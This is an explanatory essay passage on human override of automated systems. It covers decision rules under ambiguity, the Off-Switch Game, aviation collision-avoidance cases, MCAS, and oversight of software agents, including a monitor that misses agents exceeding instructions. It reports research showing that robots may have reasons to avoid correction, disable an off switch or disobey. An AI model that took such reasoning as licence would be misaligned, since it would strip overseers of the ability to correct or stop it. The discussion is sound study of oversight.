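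Machines can misjudge their own uncertainty as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received imperfect evidence of what a person wanted and could either act or wait for her approval. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the quality of the evidence. With more uncertainty than that, it was more inclined to wait but less useful. An overconfident robot had too little reason to let the person correct it.

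### When the probabilities are unknown

The supervisor may have no good reason to put the chance of a steady link at 30% rather than 70%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use "ambiguity" for situations where someone can list the possible states of the world but can't say how likely each is. They take the term from Ellsberg (1961).

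She should first rule out any option that is never better than another and is sometimes worse. If her driving had an expected harm of 1.8 on a bad link instead of 3.5, she should override whatever the odds, because she would do less harm than the shuttle in both cases. With the original figures, neither option can be ruled out this way, and different decision rules can give different answers. The table includes expected harm at a 70% chance of a steady link:

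| Option | Steady link | Bad link | Expected harm at 70% | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's plan | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Override | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Expected harm favours overriding. Calculating it requires a probability, but this doesn't have to come from a long record. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defends personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something. Dominitz and Manski object that people often have little credible basis for choosing one. If a supervisor says 70% only because she has to give a number, the calculation may produce a clear answer that depends entirely on her guess.

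The worst-case rule, which Wald studied in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), ignores the probabilities and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Here it keeps the machine's plan, because the worst-case harm is 2.0 under that plan and 3.5 under an override. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book, Savage objected that the rule was too pessimistic. A supervisor following it would leave the shuttle alone even if the link were 99% certain to be steady, although overriding would then reduce the expected harm from 2.0 to about 1.03.

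Worst-case rules can protect people who have badly misjudged the odds. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares decisions that treat estimated probabilities as exact with decisions that guard against errors in them. Guarding against errors improved the worst results, but treating the estimates as exact did better otherwise. A moderate amount of caution, 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, gave the best worst-case performance. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, found that planning for the worst could fail altogether in a simulated sailing task when the environment was very unpredictable.

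The rule's result also depends on how finely the supervisor divides up the possibilities. The 2.0 for the machine's plan is an average that includes a small chance of a head-on collision. If she considered individual outcomes instead, the worst case for both options would be that collision, and she couldn't use the rule to choose between them.

Savage proposed comparing options by their regret instead. The regret of an option is how much more harm it does than the best available choice would have done in the same circumstances. The supervisor's maximum regret is 1.0 if she keeps the machine's plan, which occurs when the link is steady, and 1.5 if she overrides, which occurs when the link is bad. Under minimax regret, she chooses the option with the smaller maximum, so she also keeps the machine's plan.

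One objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options is preferred. Imagine that the supervisor could also steer the shuttle remotely through a narrow gap on the pavement side of the lorry, with an expected harm of 0.2 on a steady link and 9.0 on a bad one. The maximum regret for the gap is 7.0, so she should reject it. But it lowers the smallest expected harm available on a steady link, which increases the maximum regret of the machine's plan from 1.0 to 1.8. The maximum for the original override is still 1.5, so she should now override under this rule, even though neither of the first two options has changed.

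Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, find a related effect in a model of someone searching among options with unknown rewards. A searcher who minimises her maximum regret often becomes more likely to give up without choosing anything as the number of options grows. Auster and Che still defend minimising maximum regret as reasonable for people who cannot or will not settle on a single set of probabilities. Savage himself later called minimax rules "ill-founded".

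Minimax regret also gives a different answer if the choice doesn't have to be all or nothing. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when either of two options could be better, the rule always favours choosing between them at random. For the shuttle, overriding with a probability of 40% gives an expected regret of 0.6 whether the link is steady or bad, compared with a maximum of 1.0 for always keeping the machine's plan. A supervisor would find it hard to justify a random choice after a crash. A company with thousands of similar cases could defend the approach more easily, because it could override in 40% of them and compare the results.

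### Using a range of probabilities

The supervisor can use the whole range of probabilities instead of choosing one number. If the chance of a steady link is somewhere between 30% and 70%, the expected harm of overriding is between 2.75 and 1.75. The expected harm of the machine's plan is 2.0, which lies inside that range, so the comparison doesn't show which option is better. Overriding would have the lower expected harm throughout a range of 65% to 80%, and the machine's plan would have the lower expected harm throughout a range of 30% to 55%. The main objection to this method is that it can leave her without an answer while the shuttle is moving.

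Some rules resolve this by using the least favourable probability in the range, an approach that Gilboa and Schmeidler formalised in 1989. Overriding then has an expected harm of 2.75, so the supervisor keeps the machine's plan. *Certified Decisions* (2025) considers a compromise, a weighted average of the expected harm under someone's best estimate and the harm in the worst case. If the supervisor's best estimate is 70% and her worst case is a bad link, she should override only if the worst case gets less than one seventh of the weight. Someone has to choose that weight, and a fairly small one is enough to reverse the decision.

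Sometimes the supervisor can use the range to decide whether to look first, even when it isn't enough to decide whether to override. Learning the truth about the link is worth 0.3 if the chance is 30%, and more if the chance is higher, up to 70%. The supervisor should therefore accept any delay that adds less than 0.3 to the harm, without deciding which probability is right.

Learning has a different value under the other rules. Under minimax regret, the supervisor would accept a delay that added as much as 1.0 of harm if she had to choose one option outright, because keeping the machine's plan risks that much regret. Under the worst-case rule, she would refuse any harmful delay, however short, because if she learned that the link was bad, she would still face the machine's 2.0 plus the harm from waiting. Neth notes that some rules for avoiding ambiguity can even lead people to refuse free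 information. This is a good reason not to rely on the worst-case rule when the supervisor has time to check.

### The Off-Switch Game

So far the supervisor has had to find out the state of the link herself. If she already knows it and the shuttle lacks that information, letting her choose whether to override puts her knowledge to use. She takes over if the link is steady and leaves the shuttle alone if it is bad, which again reduces the expected harm from 2.0 to 1.5. Her power to override therefore reduces expected harm by 0.5, the same amount as learning about the link directly.

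This is the reasoning behind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Off-Switch Game, which Garber and colleagues later extended. The robot can again act, wait for approval or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what is best for a person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. She knows how good the action would be for her. If she always chooses well, she will stop the robot only when stopping is better.

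Waiting is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. This is true even when the robot is very confident, although the benefit shrinks as its confidence grows. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

People don't always choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. To analyse less extreme cases, they model a person who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

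σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is how steeply her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, averaged over the robot's belief, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she presses the switch at random, s is zero and waiting can't help. The robot gains most from waiting when it is very uncertain and her choices closely follow what is good for her.

The shuttle shows how many mistakes the supervisor can make before her power to override does more harm than good. Let her make the wrong choice equally often on steady and bad links, and compare the result with always following the machine's plan:

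| Chance of a steady link | Value of her override if she makes no mistakes | Error rate at which the value disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 7% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 22% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 40% |

When the machine's plan is usually right, a supervisor has many more chances to make it worse than to improve it. A supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time would help in the last two rows but do harm in the first.

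The two kinds of mistake also matter separately. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the person's error rate to differ between good and bad actions. For the shuttle, let m be the share of steady links on which the supervisor fails to take over, and w the share of bad links on which she takes over anyway. At even odds, her power to override is worth

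0.5 × (1 − m) × 1.0 − 0.5 × w × 1.5.

A supervisor who misses 60% of the useful overrides but takes over on only 10% of bad links still reduces the expected harm by 0.125. A supervisor who makes every useful override but also takes over on 70% of bad links increases it by 0.025.

When a robot is already confident in its plan, even a few mistaken answers from a human can cancel the benefit of asking. Neth describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for someone called Alice. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking Alice and obeying her answer raises this to 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking.

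This is consistent with Good's theorem, even though Alice's answer is free information, because, as Neth explains, asking in order to obey is different from asking in order to learn. An assistant that could hear "no" and book anyway would never expect to do worse by listening, but an assistant that has to obey doesn't have that option. A supervisor's override has the same drawback for the shuttle, because the software can't treat her command as advice. That drawback may be acceptable, since software that could ignore her might do so because its own beliefs were mistaken.

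*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a response to the Off-Switch Game, examines the game's assumptions that the person is rational, that getting her feedback has no downside, and that the game is played only once. It shows that small changes to any of these assumptions can give the robot reason to avoid correction. In the shuttle example, if asking the supervisor added more than 0.5 to the harm, asking wouldn't be justified even if she always chose correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, which is that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch and use those instead.

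In *The Oversight Game* (2025), as in Tong's warehouse model, the person can intervene only if the machine asks. The value of an override therefore depends on how readily the machine asks as well as on the person's judgement.

### Tie-breakers

People often use a tie-breaker when they can't tell which option has the lower expected harm. If the chance of a steady link is exactly 60%, both options have an expected harm of 2.0, so any tie-breaker is harmless. The choice of tie-breaker matters more when the supervisor knows only that the chance is between 30% and 70%. Overriding could then increase the expected harm by as much as 0.75, while keeping the machine's plan could increase it by as much as 0.25.

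Favouring the reversible option makes sense if she will learn something useful while she can still change course without much harm. Otherwise, she may choose an option with more expected harm and never reverse it. She also has to check that the option is reversible. Stopping the shuttle, for example, isn't fully reversible, because another vehicle could hit it from behind before it starts again.

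Favouring the human assumes that her choices are good enough to pass the error-rate test, or that the machine is likely to be wrong in ways it can't detect. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The paper proves that, for a robot with an accurate model of the person, always obeying is the best policy only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can use her past orders to work out what she wants and sometimes do better by disobeying.

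That advantage depends on the robot's model of the person. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that follows every order. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. MIRI's *New paper*, which introduces another reply to the Off-Switch Game, argues for systems that obey shutdown commands even if much of their reasoning is faulty. Obedience might then depend only on one small component that engineers have checked.

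These are good arguments for keeping a working off switch but weaker ones for using it in a close case, because they concern the machine's errors and the supervisor may be making errors too. The bail judges, for example, made the final decisions and still did worse than their algorithm. Someone who favours the human for the sake of accountability should say so, since that reason applies whether or not the human reduces harm.

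The case for favouring the current controller is that changing control can cause harm. But the shuttle's figures of 1.0 and 3.5 already include the harm from taking over, so an extra preference for the machine would count it twice. The tie-breaker is more useful if the supervisor's estimate keeps moving between 55% and 65% as the picture flickers. Without some preference for whoever is driving, she might try to take over and hand back several times, and the figures include the harm from only one takeover.

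*Certified Decisions* offers a different reason to stay with a default. A person can limit her risk by leaving the default only when a statistical guarantee shows that the alternative is better. This protects her if the default is safe. But the shuttle's plan isn't necessarily safe just because it is already running, and the default may sometimes be more dangerous than the override.

Finally, the supervisor can require a margin, overriding only if she expects to reduce the harm by more than a set amount. This helps if her estimates tend to overstate the benefit of overriding in the cases where she considers it. In the earlier example, she overrode when she wrongly estimated the machine's harm at 3.0, because overriding appeared to reduce the harm by 0.75. A margin of 0.8 would have prevented all those wrong overrides. If her estimates already allow for that error, a margin only prevents useful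 overrides. At a 70% chance of a steady link, for example, a margin of 0.3 would stop her from overriding when doing so would reduce the expected harm by 0.25.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) derives a strict version of this rule for software that advises people. The software makes a recommendation only when people on their own make so many mistakes that the opposite advice can only help. Under the paper's assumptions, this gives the best guaranteed result. Applying the same standard to overrides would require a record of how often the machine's plan fails in similar cases. Such a record would also give the supervisor a better estimate of the plan's harm, so she may no longer need a tie-breaker.

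## Setting a standing rule

A standing rule is an instruction, fixed in advance, that sets who prevails in a class of situations. A supervisor who breaks every tie the same way is already following a rule of her own, and the company that runs the shuttles can write one for all supervisors. For example, it can allow them to veto a pass but not to interrupt one. A standing rule spares the supervisor a calculation she has no time for, but it also stops her from using what she can see in a particular case.

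### Choosing between a person and a machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The job goes to whichever has the higher expected value, calculated from the probability of a failure, each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, and the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones.

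In terms of expected harm, the person should have the job when

q(m_M − m_H)V > (1 − q)(f_H − f_M)F.

Here q is the probability of a failure. For the machine (M) and the human (H), m is the share of failures missed and f is the rate of false alarms. V is the extra harm of missing a failure instead of catching it, and F is the harm of a false alarm. The left side is the harm the human avoids by missing fewer failures, and the right side is the harm she adds by raising more false alarms.

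Suppose a shuttle's brakes have a fault on 2% of days. Software misses 5% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 4% of the other days, while a mechanic misses 20% and raises a false alarm on 1%. Over 10,000 days the software would catch 30 more faults and raise 294 more false alarms. The software should do the check if a missed fault does more than 9.8 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely if a false alarm only sends the shuttle to the workshop.

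### When permission to override pays

A company can use the same logic to decide whether to let operators override the machine at all. A ban would stop them from correcting the machine's errors, but also from overriding it when it is right.

Suppose the machine errs in 1% of cases, and operators catch 80% of its errors but wrongly override 5% of its sound actions. In 10,000 actions, they correct 80 errors and wrongly override 495 sound actions. Allowing overrides therefore reduces expected harm only if correcting an error prevents more than 495/80, or about 6.2, times the harm a wrong override causes. Only 14% of the overrides are right, despite the 5% rate of wrongly overriding sound actions, because sound actions far outnumber errors.

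The ratio depends heavily on how often the machine errs:

| Machine's error rate | Ratio needed if operators override 5% of sound actions | Ratio needed if they override 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 62 | 6.2 |
| 0.01% | 625 | 62 |

If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, letting operators override it may start to increase harm rather than reduce it, even though the operators are as good as before. To compensate, they would have to become about ten times more selective about when they override. However, the remaining errors may be the most harmful ones, so the company has to re-estimate how much harm catching an error prevents.

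The company can also set separate rules for different kinds of cases. If the shuttle errs in 0.1% of ordinary passes but in 40% of those where a police officer is directing traffic, the ratio needed is 62 in the first class and less than 0.1 in the second. The company could forbid interruptions in ordinary passes and allow them when an officer is present. This works because a supervisor can recognise an officer, whereas a rule that let her override "when the shuttle is wrong" would still require her to judge whether it was wrong.

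### Two aircraft over Japan

Aviation has a standing rule for the last seconds before a possible collision. Airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft through their transponders. If it predicts a collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, so ignoring an advisory isn't strictly an override, but they still have to choose between the machine's plan and a human alternative, often from an air traffic controller.

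On 31 January 2001, a DC-10 was cruising at about 37,000 feet near the Japanese city of Yaizu. A controller cleared a Boeing 747 to climb to 39,000 feet without realising that it would cross the DC-10's path. *Near collision over Yaizu* (ACAS II Bulletin, 2022) describes what the pilots did next.

The controller noticed the conflict when the aircraft were about ten miles apart and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's contrail and believed the controller had taken the whole situation into account, so he followed the controller. Both aircraft were now descending towards each other.

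After 15 seconds TCAS issued the DC-10 an instruction to descend faster, and after 31 seconds it issued the 747 an instruction to climb faster. Visibility was excellent, and each crew could see the other aircraft. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew descended more steeply. The 747 passed about 130 feet below the DC-10. The sudden movements injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

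Unusually, investigators could estimate what would have happened if the 747 had followed its advisory. It would have been at about 37,800 feet when the aircraft were closest, roughly 2,000 feet above the DC-10. The Japanese investigation also found that the controller had meant to send the DC-10 down but had addressed the wrong flight, a mistake the 747's pilot couldn't detect when he trusted the controller over the advisory.

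### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before they collided in its 2004 report. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

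The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The controller, who didn't know about either advisory, repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The collision killed all 71 people on both aircraft.

Guidance for such conflicts already existed, but it was easy to overlook. ICAO's *ACAS provisions and operational procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's civil aviation agency to governments two months after the collision, cites training objectives from 1997. Under these, pilots should follow the advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. The general rules of the air left the captain to choose the action that would best avoid a collision.

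ICAO later made the priority explicit, and pilots must now follow an advisory over a controller's instruction "unless doing so would clearly jeopardise the safety of the aircraft" (ACAS II Bulletin). They must never manoeuvre against an advisory, even if they think they can see the other aircraft. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, describes the same duty to obey at once. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot returns to the original clearance.

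### Why both crews need the same rule

When two aircraft both carry TCAS, their units coordinate, so that one crew is told to go up and the other to go down. Suppose each crew independently follows its advisory with a certain probability and otherwise does the opposite. The aircraft separate if both crews follow or both do the opposite. If only one follows, they go the same way:

| Chance that each crew follows | Chance that both aircraft go the same way |
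|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

When two aircraft get opposite advisories, a crew told to climb can cause a collision by descending, even if it has a good reason to descend. If the other crew follows its advisory 90% of the time, a crew that does the opposite of its own advisory will go the same way as the other aircraft 90% of the time. The rule of following the advisory helps partly because everyone knows it, as with driving on one side of the road.

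A rule that the controller always prevails could also coordinate two aircraft, but less reliably in the last seconds, because the controller has to speak to the crews one after the other and may be busy elsewhere. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation, describes a controller who was resolving another conflict when a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 approached each other at the same level. He told the 737 to descend when they were less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later TCAS told the ATR 72 to descend as well.

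ICAO's training objectives give pilots a further reason to comply with a TCAS advisory. A crew that ignores one limits the advisories the other aircraft's TCAS can issue, making that system less effective than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS.

If two automated shuttles have agreed which of them will go first through a narrow gap, a supervisor who stops only one could upset the arrangement. This problem doesn't arise when a shuttle passes a parked lorry, because the lorry isn't acting on a matching instruction.

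### How often pilots follow the rule

Pilots often don't respond as the rule requires. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports on a EUROCONTROL study of 12 months of radar data covering nine million flight hours over central and western Europe. The study found 1,373 advisories, or one every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, so few pilots have much practice outside a simulator.

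Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots had followed it correctly in 38% of cases and were flying in the opposite direction in 34%. These percentages cover only first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, not all 1,373. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international associations of controllers and pilots, called the trend "alarming".

The opposite responses are probably much rarer than that. TCAS is designed for a pilot who takes five seconds to react and then changes vertical speed at a moderate rate. In one common case, an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to level off. A pilot who responds exactly this way will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, and the study could count this as flying in the opposite direction.

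The same analysts later added a method that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's initial movement. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, give results from both methods for a corrected set of 1,176 first advisories, leaving out a type they could not assess:

| Response after eight seconds | Original method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
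| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The original method may count too many opposite responses, but this still needs to be confirmed with recordings from aircraft. Radar data arrive with a delay of a few seconds, and the tracking software smooths the altitudes.

Weak responses remain a concern after the update. Under either method, pilots correctly followed no more than a third of the advisories to climb or descend, even when they had 16 seconds. More than half of the responses were wrong when TCAS strengthened or reversed an advisory, which it does when the first one isn't working.

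Michalski and Drozdowski could not show how much harm this causes. In the closest encounters, aircraft whose pilots followed an advisory to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for those whose pilots did the opposite. But these averages come from four and two cases respectively, and they don't show what would have happened without any advisory.

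The rule has no effect on an aircraft whose TCAS is off. Over 14 days, 1.4% of airline flights had no working TCAS, and another 0.6% had it set to show nearby traffic but give no instructions.

### Advisories that nobody needed

*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) found a similar pattern in the United States. Pilots responded in 56% of 80,955 encounters near large airports in which TCAS's first instruction was to climb or descend. The test was lenient, since an aircraft only had to reach 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds to count as responding.

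Pilots were least willing to respond when an advisory would have interrupted what they were doing. They responded to 29% of advisories that reversed their current vertical movement, and to 7% when the aircraft was also approaching one of two parallel runways. Most of the advisories in this second group told a descending aircraft to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing.

Many pilots may have been right that they were in no danger. In an earlier analysis that Londner and Moss cited, 51% of US TCAS advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated in altitude by 500 feet. Approaches to parallel runways accounted for 12%, although the two groups may overlap. US rules also let pilots decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the other aircraft by sight and can stay safely clear of it.

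Even when a high share of advisories are needless, that is a weak reason to ignore one. Suppose following a needless advisory causes 1 unit of harm, because it jolts the passengers and disturbs other traffic, and ignoring a necessary one causes 10,000. The pilot should follow an advisory unless the chance that it is necessary is below 1 in 10,000. A pilot who is 99% sure that an advisory is needless should still follow it, because the remaining 1 in 100 chance is 100 times that threshold.

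Whether the exception for visual contact is justified depends on how well pilots can judge another aircraft's motion by eye. Over Yaizu, both crews could see each other's aircraft, and the investigators concluded that at high speed and altitude it is practically impossible to judge another aircraft's motion correctly until it is very close. On an approach to parallel runways, a pilot has often been watching the other aircraft for some time and knows where it is going. An exception limited to such approaches would be easier to defend than one for any aircraft in sight.

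Even so, needless advisories can do harm by making pilots doubt the necessary ones. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters and found that pilots' expected response tended to be lowest where the risk of collision was highest. Someone who assumed an average response everywhere would therefore underestimate the risk.

Designers and controllers can reduce needless advisories. About two thirds of the European advisories told pilots to level off, typically because an aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude quickly with another aircraft at the next level. According to FlightGlobal, IFATCA advises controllers not to require a fixed rate of climb or descent all the way to the assigned altitude unless necessary, so that pilots can reduce the rate earlier.

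### When the automation was wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a machine prevail when its information is wrong. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after take-off from Jakarta. According to the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report (2019), the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times, but it kept restarting. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

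The pilots could disconnect the motor that MCAS used. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft had flipped the cut-out switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so crews had to work out, while several other warnings were going off, that these switches would help. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. After they restored electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

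Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors and activates only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high. It also leaves the pilots enough control to counter it by pulling back on the column. The US regulator accepted these changes in November 2020.

A Qantas Airbus A330 had a similar failure in October 2008. Bad data from one unit led the flight computers to push the nose down twice, and the captain reported that his first pull on the stick seemed to do nothing. At least 119 people were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011). In both aircraft, the pilots could tell that the nose was not too high, while the software relied on data indicating that it was.

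### What a binding rule needs

These accidents suggest three conditions for telling people to let a machine prevail:

| Condition | TCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Tested reliability | Years of monitoring in service | Relied on one sensor at a time, with no cross-check |
| Known exceptions | Pilots learn when other warnings take priority | Pilots had not been told that it existed |
| A way out | Pilots keep the controls and may refuse an advisory that endangers the aircraft | Switches that pilots had to identify under pressure, then a wheel that was hard to turn |

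The amount of testing a rule needs depends on the harm at stake. Suppose the operators who catch 80% of errors and wrongly override 5% of sound actions prevent 100 times as much harm by catching an error as they cause by a wrong override. Forbidding overrides then reduces harm only if the machine errs in fewer than about 1 in 1,600 cases. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 4,800 test cases without a single error. The cases also have to resemble those the rule will cover, including sensor faults, since thousands of flights with working sensors wouldn't have revealed how MCAS behaved with a broken one.

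The people who must follow the rule need to know its exceptions beforehand. Warnings about the ground or sudden changes in wind take priority over TCAS, and TCAS gives no advisories below about 1,000 feet. ICAO expects pilots to know these limits, and to know that TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a transponder. A pilot who has learned them doesn't have to decide in 20 seconds whether an advisory accounts for the ground.

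A standing rule's way out lets a person take control in cases that nobody listed. It has to work quickly enough to matter, and the person has to be able to fly or drive safely afterwards. If it is very easy to use, people may make the wrong overrides that the rule was meant to prevent. One compromise is to leave the control available but make it harder to use, as with a steering wheel that stiffens against a dangerous lane change. Another is to require strong evidence for an override, as aviation does with the word "clearly".

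The company should also review the rule when the machine changes. In an encounter like the one over Yaizu, the version of TCAS in use then could not reverse its advisories when one crew manoeuvred against its own, but the version now mandatory in Europe can. Reviewers need more than a pilot's impression to identify needless or harmful advisories. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* recommends combining aircraft recordings, radar data and reports from both pilots and controllers before judging whether an advisory was useful.

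### Permission rules for software agents

Users of software agents set standing rules when they choose which actions need approval. For example, a user might let a coding agent read files but require it to ask before deleting one.

*The Oversight Game* models such an arrangement. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask". At the same time, the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the person oversees, in which case she can change or stop it.

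The main result is that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by switching from asking to acting alone can't make the person worse off by doing so. The first condition is that the game has a shared "potential", a quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The potential therefore rises when the agent gains by switching. The person's payoff equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the agent's strategy. The second condition is that this term doesn't fall when the agent asks less often. Since the potential rises and the term doesn't fall, her payoff can't fall.

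A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same payoff, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. In one experiment, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For a single step considered alone, if oversight always works, asking and overseeing are worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

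In that experiment, the agent had learned an efficient route through a simulated grid before the researchers put lava on that route in three places. The simulated person knew which moves would enter the lava but not where the goal was, so she corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. The agent learned to ask for oversight near the lava, and the person learned to provide it there. Unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps with intervention fell from around half to 28%.

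A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an agent had to carry out vague instructions with tools such as email or a smart lock. Two language models learned when to ask and when to oversee. One model played the person, so the experiment shows that two programs can learn to coordinate but not whether a busy human would.

The shared payoff doesn't guarantee a safe result either. Suppose the agent never asks and the person never oversees. The person would approve everything even if the agent started asking, and the agent would still act without asking if the person started overseeing. Since neither can prevent an unsafe action by changing strategy alone, both may keep their current strategies. *The Oversight Game* proves that a safe arrangement with as little oversight as possible exists, but not that the two will find it. A designer could help by requiring approval at the start and relaxing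 the rule later.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if the payoffs differ. Suppose each player's payoff differs from the shared one by up to κ at every step, and γ is the weight on the next step relative to the current one. A switch that benefits the agent could reduce the person's total payoff by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this is 40, almost as large as the loss from an unsafe step in the grid. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

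### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This could mean that most requests were sound or that people had stopped reading them. If 1% of the requested actions were harmful and users rejected all of those, six of every seven rejections would have been of harmless actions, though a user may reject a harmless action because she has thought of a better one.

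Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to approve fewer actions in advance and intervene when they see something they don't like.

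This may be a sensible way to divide attention, but the data don't show whether those interruptions reduced harm. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Waiting to interrupt is a poor rule for actions such as payments and database migrations, where stopping halfway can itself cause harm.

In auto mode, a second model takes over part of the user's job of reviewing actions. Anthropic reported that the model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use and missed 17% of a set of 52 actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Applying Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion also requires knowing what share of such actions users miss, which can't be inferred from the approval rate.

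### Whether people should have the last word

Some people think a human should always have final authority over an autonomous system. One argument is accountability. If an operator has to answer for what happens, she should be able to change it, and an injured person should be able to find someone responsible.

But an operator with authority only on paper may get the blame without having control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they could barely influence. A company can instead be accountable for the rule it sets, and an operator for following it. Responsibility also doesn't have to fall on whoever made the final decision. In the near-collision over Yaizu, that was the 747's pilot, but Japanese courts convicted two controllers.

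Another argument for allowing overrides is that people learn from them. Overrides can reveal errors that the designers missed, and they keep operators in practice, which Bainbridge thought was necessary. A company that forbids overrides may not find out that its machine has become unreliable on a certain street.

However, the company can learn much of the same by having supervisors record their disagreements without acting on them, or by allowing overrides in a random sample of cases and comparing the results. Operators can practise in simulators. These methods work best where errors do little harm. A supervisor who sees the shuttle about to hit a child should be free to stop it.

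The strongest reason for human authority is that no rule covers every situation. A fault in one version of the software can also affect every vehicle at once, while operators' mistakes are usually more scattered. These reasons support letting operators make exceptions to the rule and stop the whole fleet, but they don't show that people should decide every ordinary case. Having final authority made results worse for most of the bail judges but better for the merchants who corrected forecasts.

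People can also keep their authority by setting the rule and leaving individual cases to the machine. Governments and airlines decided that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller, and they can change that decision. Pilots who follow an advisory are carrying out a human decision made earlier, with more time and evidence. This argument is less convincing when the rule is never reviewed or the people it affects had no say in it.

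### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

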